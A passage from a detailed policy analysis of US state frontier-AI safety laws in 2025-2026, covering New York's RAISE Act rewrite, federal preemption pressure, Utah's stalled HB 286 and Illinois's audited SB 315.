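| FCC disclosure standard | Probably outside its scope | Directly exposed |
| Subjects exempted from the federal bill | Not covered | Not covered |

The wording of the entry on truthful outputs does not exclude the RAISE Act. If the developer in the bioweapons example adds a filter that blocks accurate instructions for making a pathogen, so that it can lawfully release its model in New York, an official determined to list the act could argue that it forces a model to alter truthful outputs. The argument looks weak, because a refusal states nothing false and the entry was evidently written with Colorado in mind.

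The passage on disclosure requires the Commerce Department to list only laws that may compel disclosure unconstitutionally. A drafter could have lowered that risk by limiting the publication duties to facts and existing policies, whether or not the state also bans unsafe releases.

For the RAISE Act, the two readings conflict less than they seem to. The act already required publication, so removing the prohibition would have made it look less onerous without exposing it to any new objection. Replacing the prohibition with new disclosure requirements would have reduced that advantage. The order therefore gave New York a limited reason to drop a prohibition, while the moratorium had given it none.

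The strength of that reason depended on the officials applying the order. The attorney general had to consult Sacks on which laws to challenge, and the Commerce Department had to consult him on its list. The order gives no score or threshold that legislators could draft a law to meet, and no procedure for taking an amended law off the list. A state that softened its law in December 2025 would not have learned until March whether the change was enough.

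## How New York lost its deployment prohibition, December 2025 to March 2026

On December 9, 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed removing the deployment prohibition from New York's RAISE Act. President Trump had announced his executive order against state AI laws the day before, and he signed it on December 11. New York's legislature had kept the prohibition while Congress debated a moratorium, so Hochul's decision is the best available test of whether federal pressure changed the text of a state law.

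### Pressure on the governor before December

Industry groups had been asking Hochul to stop or change the bill since it passed in June. *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025), from the trade association NetChoice, called the bill's approach "exacting, yet vague" and complained that it added to a patchwork of state rules on a national issue. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. It also spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against RAISE and other New York bills, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

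Transformer published those figures in early October, just after California's Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and listed the prohibition among the provisions Hochul might cut. She could do so through a chapter amendment, a New York practice in which the governor signs a bill after the legislature promises to pass agreed changes the next year. Insiders thought a veto unlikely now that California had a law, but worried that she would weaken the bill under industry pressure. The congressional moratorium had failed three months earlier, and Republican leaders had not yet announced their attempt to revive it through the defense bill. But in July the White House had proposed limiting AI-related federal funding for states with burdensome AI laws.

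On November 17, the day the defense-bill plan became public, the super PAC Leading the Future named Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, as its first target (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025). Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan. Super PACs may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale. By December 3, Alphabet and Meta had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

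### From the rewrite to the signature

On Monday, December 8, Trump announced that he would sign an order that week. Hochul told reporters the same day that "it would be devastating if the federal government removed our ability" to protect residents. She also called New York "an AI supportive state" and thought AI rules should come from Washington. Bores and Andrew Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, responded that states "must fight back" in *Trump's Ban on State AI Safeguards is a Reckless Giveaway* (New York State Senate, 2025). They kept promoting the bill as passed.

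Hochul called the bill up for a decision that Monday, and the Senate delivered it on Tuesday, leaving her less than two weeks to sign or veto it. On Tuesday she sent the sponsors a marked-up copy that crossed out the whole bill, including the deployment prohibition, and substituted the text of SB 53 almost word for word. Lapowsky broke the story in Transformer, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, relying on two anonymous sources who had reviewed the document. City & State, a New York magazine, then obtained a draft and described it in Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025).

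Trump signed the order on Thursday, December 11. At that point, three anonymous sources told City & State that neither side would compromise, and that a veto looked likely if the rewrite was Hochul's last offer. Legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law. Talks continued into the following week, and the sponsors won several changes but did not get the prohibition back.

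Hochul signed the bill on Friday, December 19, eight days after the order (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). She formally signed the June text, including the prohibition, together with a memo recording the agreement to change it. Gounardes introduced the Senate version of the chapter amendment, S8828, on January 8, 2026; the Assembly version is A9449. Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*.

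Under the June text, the act took effect on March 19, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment moved the effective date to January 1, 2027, but Hochul signed it eight days after the original act had taken effect. On paper, New York therefore seems to have had a deployment prohibition in force for those eight days, although the legislators who wrote it had agreed three months earlier to repeal it.

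### What the amendment removed and added

The text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) repeals and replaces the entire article that the June bill created. The table below also shows Hochul's opening proposal, as described by City & State and people who had seen it.

| Provision | Bill passed in June | Proposal of December 9 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prohibition | No deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
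| Safeguards before deployment | "Appropriate safeguards" against that risk | None | None |
| Safety document | Testing procedures in detail, and protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | How the developer "approaches" a list of subjects | How the developer "handles" those subjects, "in detail" |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including events that only show increased risk | Within 15 days, mostly after harm | Within 72 hours, mostly after harm |
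| Who bears the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered above $5 million in computing cost | No special rule | No special rule |
| Dedicated state office | None | None | New office with power to make rules |
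| Filing and fee | None | None | Required of large developers |

The amendments removed more than the prohibition. The June bill let the attorney general seek an injunction, which could have stopped a release, but the amended act authorizes only civil penalties. It also drops the duty to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and the attorney general's right to see the safety document without the developer's own redactions. The June bill also barred a developer from using a dangerous model in its own business. The amended act instead requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

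The amendment's statement of legislative intent echoes the old standard by mentioning developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it creates no duty.

The 72-hour deadline is the most important change the sponsors won back. It also applies when a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But the amended law covers fewer incidents than the June bill did. The June bill would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, even before the thieves used them, if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law requires a report of such a theft only once someone has died or been injured.

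The change from "approaches" to "handles", with the words "in detail", matters less. The attorney general can cite the new wording against a vague framework, but the developer still decides what to do about a failed test, and a detailed account of a weak policy would comply.

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country" (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*). Bores said they had shown that SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling. Their joint announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), listed the new office, faster reporting and higher fines for repeat violations among their gains over California, but did not mention the prohibition.

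Several law firms exaggerate what Hochul cut. Cooley lists an annual outside audit and protections for employees among the provisions the amendment removed, and DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the audit as part of the signed act. Legislators had deleted the audit and the employee protections in June, before the bill passed. Hochul's negotiations removed the prohibition and the required safeguards.

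### A deployment condition that ignores risk

Section 1428 of the amended law still has a sentence that reads like a ban: "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the new office's costs. This wording is broader than the old prohibition, which exempted training. California has no equivalent provision.

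Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must give the developer's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company lists everyone who holds 5 percent or more, including former holders from the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only holders of at least 50 percent. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially.

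These filing rules do not depend on what a model can do. The developer in the bioweapons example would file the same statement whether its model passed or failed the test, and could release several models under one filing. The section gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, even if all its models are harmless.

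The office may prescribe what the statement contains, and section 1429 lets it consider further reporting and publication requirements, so it might ask for information about risk, such as test results. A developer would still satisfy the section by answering truthfully and paying. A regulation allowing the office to block a release would go well beyond reporting, and a court would probably reject it because legislators had just repealed the provision that barred unsafe releases.

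Section 1428 has an ordinary administrative purpose. It gives officials a contact after an incident, identifies the company's owners, and uses a fee to pay the people who read the reports. The sponsors presented the fee as a way to make developers fund their own oversight.

### The governor's stated objection

Hochul wrote in her approval memo that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She described the agreed changes as "clarifications" that would include frameworks with "standardized criteria".

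Her objection applies well to the prohibition, because the bill never defined "unreasonable risk". Ranjit Singh of Data & Society, a research institute, told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable", though he saw the same problem in many laws. The amended act is easier to follow in one respect, because a company can check on the day of a release whether it has published every required disclosure.

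The memo is less convincing as an explanation of the whole rewrite. Hochul could have made the rule precise by defining the risk, or by barring only releases that fail the developer's own tests, which is how Bores usually described it. She also deleted some of the bill's most exact provisions, such as the $5 million threshold for models trained on another model's outputs. The new criteria are standardized only in that every large developer must address the same ten subjects, and each still chooses its own danger thresholds.

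### Lobbyists and the super PAC

Lobbyists for AI companies specifically asked Hochul to remove the prohibition, arguing that it was vague and could stifle innovation, according to WRVO's *Gov. Kathy Hochul wants to soften New York’s AI bill*. Companies also urged her to bring the bill closer to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Her proposal made both changes. The lobbyists had called the prohibition vague before Hochul gave that as her reason for removing it, so her stated reason may also reflect their influence.

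Both sides of the fight over RAISE also reportedly raised money for Hochul. David Dayen, executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway and the trade group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the bill for months and backed Leading the Future. Supporters of RAISE held a fundraiser too, and Lapowsky reports that one Bores held for Hochul raised $250,000. Dayen's anonymous sources suggested that she had delayed acting on the bill so that she could collect from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, said that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions".

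Lapowsky's anonymous sources also said that the rewrite went beyond what Tech:NYC had sought, because the group had indicated during negotiations that it preferred some of RAISE's wording to California's. If so, Hochul did more than accept that group's edits. She may have listened to other companies, or wanted New York's law to match one that another Democratic governor had already signed.

Leading the Future released its first advertisement against Bores in the week of the rewrite, more than six months before the primary. The ad attacked the RAISE Act for creating a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". An anonymous source who had reviewed Hochul's changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Bores similarly told Rolling Stone, as quoted by Fox News, that he took the campaign as "a message to the governor", who faced reelection in 2026, that she might be next.

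Both accounts are guesses about Hochul's state of mind, and Bores was campaigning against the super PAC when he gave his. The advertisement appeared too late to explain much about a document she sent out the same week, although the super PAC had announced its target in November. She also made concessions to the sponsors after the advertisement ran. There is good evidence that lobbying shaped her proposal, but little evidence that fear of the super PAC did.

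Bores lost the Democratic primary of June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly, who led by 39 percent to 35 with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Leading the Future had spent roughly $8 million against Bores. One of its advertisements, a $1 million spot, attacked him for having worked at Palantir, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026), even though a Palantir cofounder was among the group's donors.

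The result was a poor victory for opponents of AI regulation, because Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned against attributing the result simply to super PAC money. Lasher also had the backing of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and groups that favor regulation also spent money on the race. Nationally, super PACs that want lighter rules have spent about $22 million on the 2026 elections, and those that want stricter ones have spent nearly $28 million, according to Fortune (2026). None of this could have influenced Hochul in December, when she could judge the threat only by how much the group had promised to spend.

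### A single standard with California

Hochul's proposal looked like an attempt to match California. She crossed out the whole bill, including parts that had drawn little public complaint, when striking one sentence would have removed the prohibition. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reports that on the day she signed, she said the law built on California's framework, "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind.

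Julie Samuels, the president of Tech:NYC, made the same case to WRVO, saying that matching laws would amount to "a de facto national standard" because every major technology company operates in both states. In Tech:NYC's *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), she welcomed the laws' alignment as a step toward "reducing patchwork policy". According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support for the act and told The New York Times that similar laws in two large states were good for AI policy. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against the act's sponsor.

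A standard shared with California was attractive to a governor because companies could prepare one framework and one kind of transparency report for both states. New York's prohibition would have removed much of this benefit, since a developer that could not release a model in New York might well have delayed it everywhere. The 72-hour deadline causes much less trouble because a company can send its report to New York first and the same facts to California later. This may be why the sponsors could win back the deadline but not the prohibition.

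Matching SB 53 also had a drawback, because large developers already had to follow that law in California. A copy would mostly have let New York's attorney general punish the same failures. One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources saw little difference between signing such a bill and vetoing it.

Uniformity does not explain why New York had to move to California's level, since the two states would also have matched if California had adopted a prohibition. But SB 53 was already law and would take effect on January 1, 2026, while Hochul could still rewrite RAISE. She was also willing to accept some differences: the final act has its own regulator, its own deadline, higher penalties for repeat violations and a filing requirement that California lacks. The wish for one standard, which companies had pressed on her, explains the base text better than it explains the finished law.

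### The federal threat

The timing is the strongest evidence that Washington caused the change. Hochul called the bill up on the day Trump announced the order and proposed her rewrite a day later. The leaked November draft included a complaint about "subjective safety standards", which fits the prohibition. WRVO also reported that Hochul had acknowledged the order was now part of her decision-making. This is the closest to direct evidence, but it is the station's paraphrase. In the remarks it quotes, she objects to federal interference and does not say that the order gave her a reason to soften the bill.

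Hochul's deadline is a simpler explanation for the timing. Dayen reported that she had to decide by December 31, so she would have had to open final negotiations around then anyway. Copying another state's statute takes little time, so the dates do not prove that her staff had begun before Trump's announcement. Transformer's October article matters more because it shows that people already expected industry pressure to get the prohibition removed from the bill when no override was moving in Congress.

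Copying SB 53 also offered little protection from the White House, whose draft order had attacked that law by name. After Trump signed the order, Hochul accepted changes that made her proposal stricter by adding a regulator, a fee and a faster deadline. A governor trying to keep her state's law off a list of "onerous" ones had little reason to accept those changes that week. Hochul publicly presented the act as a response to federal inaction, and Bores claimed that they had defeated Trump's attempt to stop it.

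Preemption may still have had an indirect effect by making a common state standard more attractive. Nearly identical laws in two large states would weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork, which would help a governor who wanted states to keep the power to regulate. Hochul said on December 8 that she wanted to keep that power, and her office repeatedly called New York's approach "a model for the nation". On this explanation, she gave up the prohibition to protect the rest of the law, and her defiance of Trump is consistent with her preference for California's text.

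But neither she nor her spokespeople gave that as a reason. She and Samuels justified aligning with California by citing the lack of a federal standard, a reason that would have applied even if nobody in Washington had threatened state laws. Dayen suggested that state laws might instead influence federal policy. He argued that technology companies were working in Washington and the state capitals at once, and might no longer need Trump's help if they could win light, uniform rules from the states.

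The threat from Washington probably added to Hochul's reasons for choosing California's text, and the record does not rule out this indirect effect. But she would likely have asked for much the same rewrite without the threat. She already had California's text as a model, companies were asking her to adopt it, and people had expected her to weaken the bill since October.

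## Federal pressure and state legislation in 2026: Utah, Colorado and Illinois

When Governor Hochul rewrote New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, nobody could know how vigorously federal officials would carry out President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Legislators in other states had more evidence in 2026. The White House opposed a frontier-model bill in Utah that did not ban deployment, and the bill died. Less than three months later, Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a law stricter than California's.

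### How far officials carried out the order

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state AI laws was due on March 11, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts expected the Justice Department's task force to choose its targets from the list. In June, the Associated Press reviewed the order's effects in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), published by ABC News. The article mentions the list only as something the order told the department to draw up and names no law on it, so readers could not tell from it whether the department considered California's SB 53 or New York's act onerous.

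The AP also reported that the White House had given no indication of carrying out its threats to sue states over their AI laws or withhold money. This does not rule out undisclosed pressure on individual states.

The AP's wording also seems to conflict with accounts of what happened in Colorado. That state's AI Act was meant to prevent discrimination by automated systems and set no conditions on releasing frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over it, and the Justice Department supported the suit, according to Westword, a Denver newspaper. Both accounts can be right, because the AP probably meant only lawsuits that the federal government started itself, and this one was started by a company. Still, the AP's wording understates the federal role, because the department took a side in court against a state AI law.

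Colorado's legislators rewrote the act before any court ruled, so the case set no precedent for frontier laws. Federal support for xAI may have hurried them, but they also faced other pressure. The AP attributes the wider retreat from AI bias laws to governors who thought such laws were too burdensome for the industry.

In August, the Justice Department again supported xAI, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. According to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its views in someone else's lawsuit. The White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Minnesota's ban is arguably such a law, so the White House's promise protected states less than it seemed to.

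In July, almost four months after its March deadline, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. Under its theory, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) summarizes it, a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts an AI system's outputs toward undisclosed aims, such as an ideological agenda, and away from what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC (2026) wrote that a state law that appears to coerce companies into doing this is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Its example was Colorado's act, which the state had already revised.

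The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EFF (2026) also argued that the First Amendment bars the commission from deciding which AI outputs are accurate enough. EPIC (2026) argued that the commission had not shown how a company deceives anyone by obeying a state law. This seems the hardest objection to answer, because state laws are public and a company that follows one is hardly pursuing a hidden aim.

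News From The States' *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) describes the proposal as part of a campaign against laws the administration considers ideologically biased. The proposal has little bearing on the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, because they require documents and reports but not changes to outputs. Even under a deployment prohibition, a developer that blocked instructions for making a pathogen could avoid the charge of deception by disclosing the filter, for instance in its transparency report.

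In November the Justice Department created another task force. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports that the new task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. Its purpose is closer to that of frontier laws than to that of the litigation task force, whose job is to challenge those laws.

### Utah's disclosure bill

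The federal government's most effective intervention against a frontier AI bill in early 2026 did not require a lawsuit or a grant condition. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, had sponsored the bill, HB 286, which followed the style of SB 53 and added protections for children.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) would have applied mainly to frontier developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. The bill would have required them to write, publish and follow a public safety plan detailing how they set danger thresholds, apply safeguards and review risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Before deploying a new frontier model, a developer would have had to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if it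 ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use.

The bill did not prohibit deployment. Its section on "prohibited conduct" barred only materially false or misleading statements and omissions. The developer in the bioweapons example could have published its failed test one day and released the model the next, unless its own plan promised otherwise. The bill also did not require an outside audit.

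Utah's bill was stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. California lets a developer publish its report on the day of release, while Utah's bill would have required the summaries beforehand. The bill would also have made developers report any theft or accidental release of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. It set a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations, three times California's.

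On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It did not cite any provision of the bill, any federal statute or the executive order. Axios first reported the memo in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026).

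Officials had also been talking to Fiefia for several weeks. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, they urged him to drop the bill and told him that no changes would make it acceptable. A sponsor told this has no reason to remove a strict provision, because a milder bill would meet the same opposition.

Fiefia kept defending the bill, largely as a measure to protect children. On the House floor he told the story of Adam, a teenager who, he said, had used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. He said the developer had released the chatbot two weeks early to beat a competitor. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) quotes him as saying, "They didn't follow their own safety protocols." The bill addressed this kind of conduct by requiring developers to follow a published plan. Skipping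 tests promised in the plan would have been unlawful, although a developer could have promised fewer tests.

A House committee had unanimously supported HB 286, according to News From The States. Then House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside. The House never held a final vote, and BillTrack50 lists the bill among those not passed on March 6. Speaker Mike Schultz said legislators would keep studying the proposal and that he understood the administration's concerns.

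The advocacy group Parents RISE! complained that "unelected officials in D.C." were trying to kill a bill it considered the bare minimum. In a joint letter quoted by the law firm Mintz (2026), Republican state legislators objected to federal pressure on Utah and other states to drop bills on the risks of leading AI labs. The letter shows that some state Republicans disagreed with the White House, but it did not revive the bill.

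The bill had unanimous committee support before the memo and stalled soon afterwards, and the speaker referred to the administration's concerns. This suggests that the memo had an effect but does not prove that it was decisive, and Snider may have had other reasons. Utah also had its BEAD grant at stake, although the memo did not mention the grant. There is no comparable evidence that federal pressure changed SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

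The administration's opposition to Utah's HB 286 seems to weaken two ideas about how states might protect their AI laws. Bullock had suggested in December that a state could do this by focusing a law on children. HB 286 included child protection, and Mintz notes that the administration opposed it even though the order had seemed to allow an exemption for child safety. The other idea was that officials might spare a law that only required disclosure. Utah bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept advancing, according to News From The States, so the White House seems to have objected specifically to rules for frontier developers, even mild ones.

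### The Illinois bill that had a prohibition

Illinois Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, filed HB 4705 on January 29, 2026, seven weeks after Trump signed the order, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 4705* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have prohibited a large developer from using or deploying a frontier model "if doing so would pose unreasonable catastrophic risk".

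Two further duties supported this ban. A developer would have had to put appropriate safeguards in place by the time it released a model, and to write a safety plan that, if carried out successfully, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. SB 53 has no such minimum standard.

Mary Edly-Allen, a Democratic state senator, filed two bills on February 3. One, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), had the same title and official summary as HB 4705. Cutinello reports that she later presented it to a Senate panel. The other, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), was closer to California's law. Its official summary lists a published framework, incident reports and a public computing cluster called ILCompute, but no ban on releases.

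A day later, Senator Bill Cunningham, also a Democrat, proposed a very different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol, followed it and published a transparency report. A developer could instead have kept its tests secret and accepted the ordinary risk of lawsuits. A voluntary scheme like this would probably have survived every version of the 2025 moratorium.

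The House returned HB 4705 to its Rules Committee on March 27, apparently because the bill had missed a deadline, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4705* (2026). In May, Edly-Allen replaced the entire text of SB 315, a business bill that had been idle since April 2025, and reused the title of her disclosure bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dated May 11, contained neither a deployment prohibition nor a duty to install safeguards. Her May 19 replacement did not add them, and the last amendment, on May 21, only shortened the definition of a frontier developer.

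Legislators advanced SB 315 instead of a separate bill that contained a prohibition; they did not remove one from SB 315. The table compares the main Illinois texts, including an older bill of Didech's, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*.

| Text | Rule on unsafe releases | Outside audit | If federal rules appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didech's older bill | No ban, but the attorney general could seek a court order against an imminent catastrophic threat | Yearly | No provision |
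| HB 4705, January 2026 | Ban on use and deployment, plus required safeguards | Yearly | Attorney general may accept compliance with federal rules that are at least equivalent |
| Cunningham's bill, February 2026 | None | None | Act lapses if federal requirements overlap with it |
| SB 315, May 11 | None | Yearly from 2027 | Federal rules may replace incident reporting |
| SB 315, May 19 | None | Yearly from 2028 | Federal rules may replace the act's duties, but only if they include equivalent audits |

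Didech's older bill shows that a state can restrict a release without a general ban. Under that bill, if the developer in the bioweapons example had been about to publish its failed model for anyone to download, the attorney general could have asked a judge to stop it, but would have had to prove that the threat was imminent. SB 315 contains no similar power, although it leaves remedies under other laws intact.

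LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on May 27. Didech was by then the House sponsor. The Republican leaders of both chambers, John Curran and Tony McCombie, became cosponsors. Illinois Senate GOP (2026) later publicized the law as modeled on California's and New York's. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6.

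Edly-Allen had already dismissed the federal threat. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," she told the AP. At the signing, she said legislators were "not willing to wait for Congress to act" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

### What the auditor checks

SB 315 copies most of SB 53, including the requirement that a developer's framework describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. It takes the 72-hour deadline for incident reports and the filing requirement from New York, and adds a yearly outside audit.

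Under the Illinois General Assembly's text of May 19, the auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with one section of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must describe any material deviation, the developer's reasons for it, and possible improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the rules.

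Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The compliance audit does not cover incident reporting, whistleblower protection or the filing requirement, because these are in other sections.

The auditor does not have to judge whether the developer's danger thresholds are sensible, its framework is adequate or a model is safe to release. If the developer promises in its framework only to "consider" a failed test, minutes showing that managers discussed the result for an hour before approving the release should be enough for the auditor to find the developer compliant.

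If the developer in the bioweapons example had made a stricter promise, the auditor would reach a different finding, but the model might still reach the market. Suppose the developer has promised to withhold any model that fails, and releases one anyway in March 2028. An auditor who finishes the yearly review in December reports the breach. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, so the public may not learn of the breach until January 2029, ten months after the release. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation. A bad audit does not by itself require the developer to withdraw the model, and the auditor cannot order a withdrawal.

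The audit still makes a published promise more valuable than in California, because an auditor with access to internal records will check it every year. A company that expects this may keep its promises more carefully or make vaguer ones.

The audit in HB 4705 would not have enforced that bill's ban on unsafe releases either. The auditor would have checked only compliance with the developer's plan, the plan's clarity, redactions, and misleading statements. SB 315 has a broader audit that covers a whole section, but that section contains no ban. The first print of New York's bill, in March 2025, had combined a ban with the broader kind of audit.

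Edly-Allen's changes between May 11 and May 19 tightened the requirements for auditors but let developers withhold more from state officials. The first text required only that auditors follow "best practices", while the second added the rules on expertise and financial independence. The first text let state officials see the report with only the redactions that federal law required, while the second also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the officials' copy.

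Schweikert (2026) reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that lawmakers amended the bill in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state relations for Anthropic, said after the House vote that "this kind of enforceable accountability matters more than ever".

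Ninia Linero, representing TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the audit would make private companies reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Didech replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Linero's objection would be stronger if the audit assessed whether models are safe. Checking whether a company kept its own promises takes less judgment, though vague promises can make that difficult too.

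Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, when large developers must file their disclosure statements, while the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The delay gives auditors time to prepare. The duty to publish a transparency report has no later start date, so it seems to apply from 2027, even though a large developer's report must summarize risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. In practice the gap should be small, since California already requires a framework.

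### Why Illinois chose disclosure

Neither the bills nor their dated histories give a reason for advancing SB 315 instead of HB 4705. It seems unlikely that Illinois leaders were trying to avoid a confrontation with the White House, although its memo to Utah arrived two weeks after Didech filed his prohibition. Edly-Allen had introduced her disclosure bill nine days before the memo, and the memo gave little reason to prefer disclosure because it condemned a disclosure bill. Legislators trying to placate Washington would probably not have added an audit that neither California nor New York required.

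The wish to match other states explains more. Legislators sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists, according to CNHI, a newspaper group. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the same approach, calling it "reverse federalism". The three states have about 20 percent of the country's population, but Illinois lawmakers estimated their share of its AI market at about 40 percent. A prohibition would have set Illinois apart from the other two states on whether companies can release a model, which is the question companies care about most.

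Law firms disagree about how closely the three laws match. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized", while Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork". The first description seems more accurate for frontier developers, because a company can use much the same framework and transparency report in all three states and hire an auditor for Illinois.

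Earlier defeats probably mattered too. The AP reported that state legislators had turned to narrower AI bills after governors vetoed or derailed broader ones. By the time Didech filed HB 4705, two Democratic governors had rejected deployment prohibitions. In these accounts, Pritzker had not publicly threatened to do the same, so the effect of those defeats is inferred from what happened in other states.

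The Illinois act anticipates federal legislation. It allows the state's emergency agency to let developers comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of the state act, provided that the federal rules include audits and incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal copy of SB 53 would not qualify because it would lack audits. The clause would not protect the act if Congress expressly preempted it.

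### Lawsuits under existing law

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general took another approach, filing separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, they alleged that the company had broken laws on unfair and deceptive trade practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing.

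Such laws apply to every kind of business, so they are less exposed to preemption than a statute written for frontier developers. The Cruz–Blackburn compromise of June 2025 expressly listed them among the laws states could keep, subject to its disputed undue-burden test. But a deception claim depends on what a company told its customers. A state could sue the developer in the bioweapons example if it advertised its failed model as safe. The state would have a much weaker case if the developer published the failure prominently and made no reassuring claims, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

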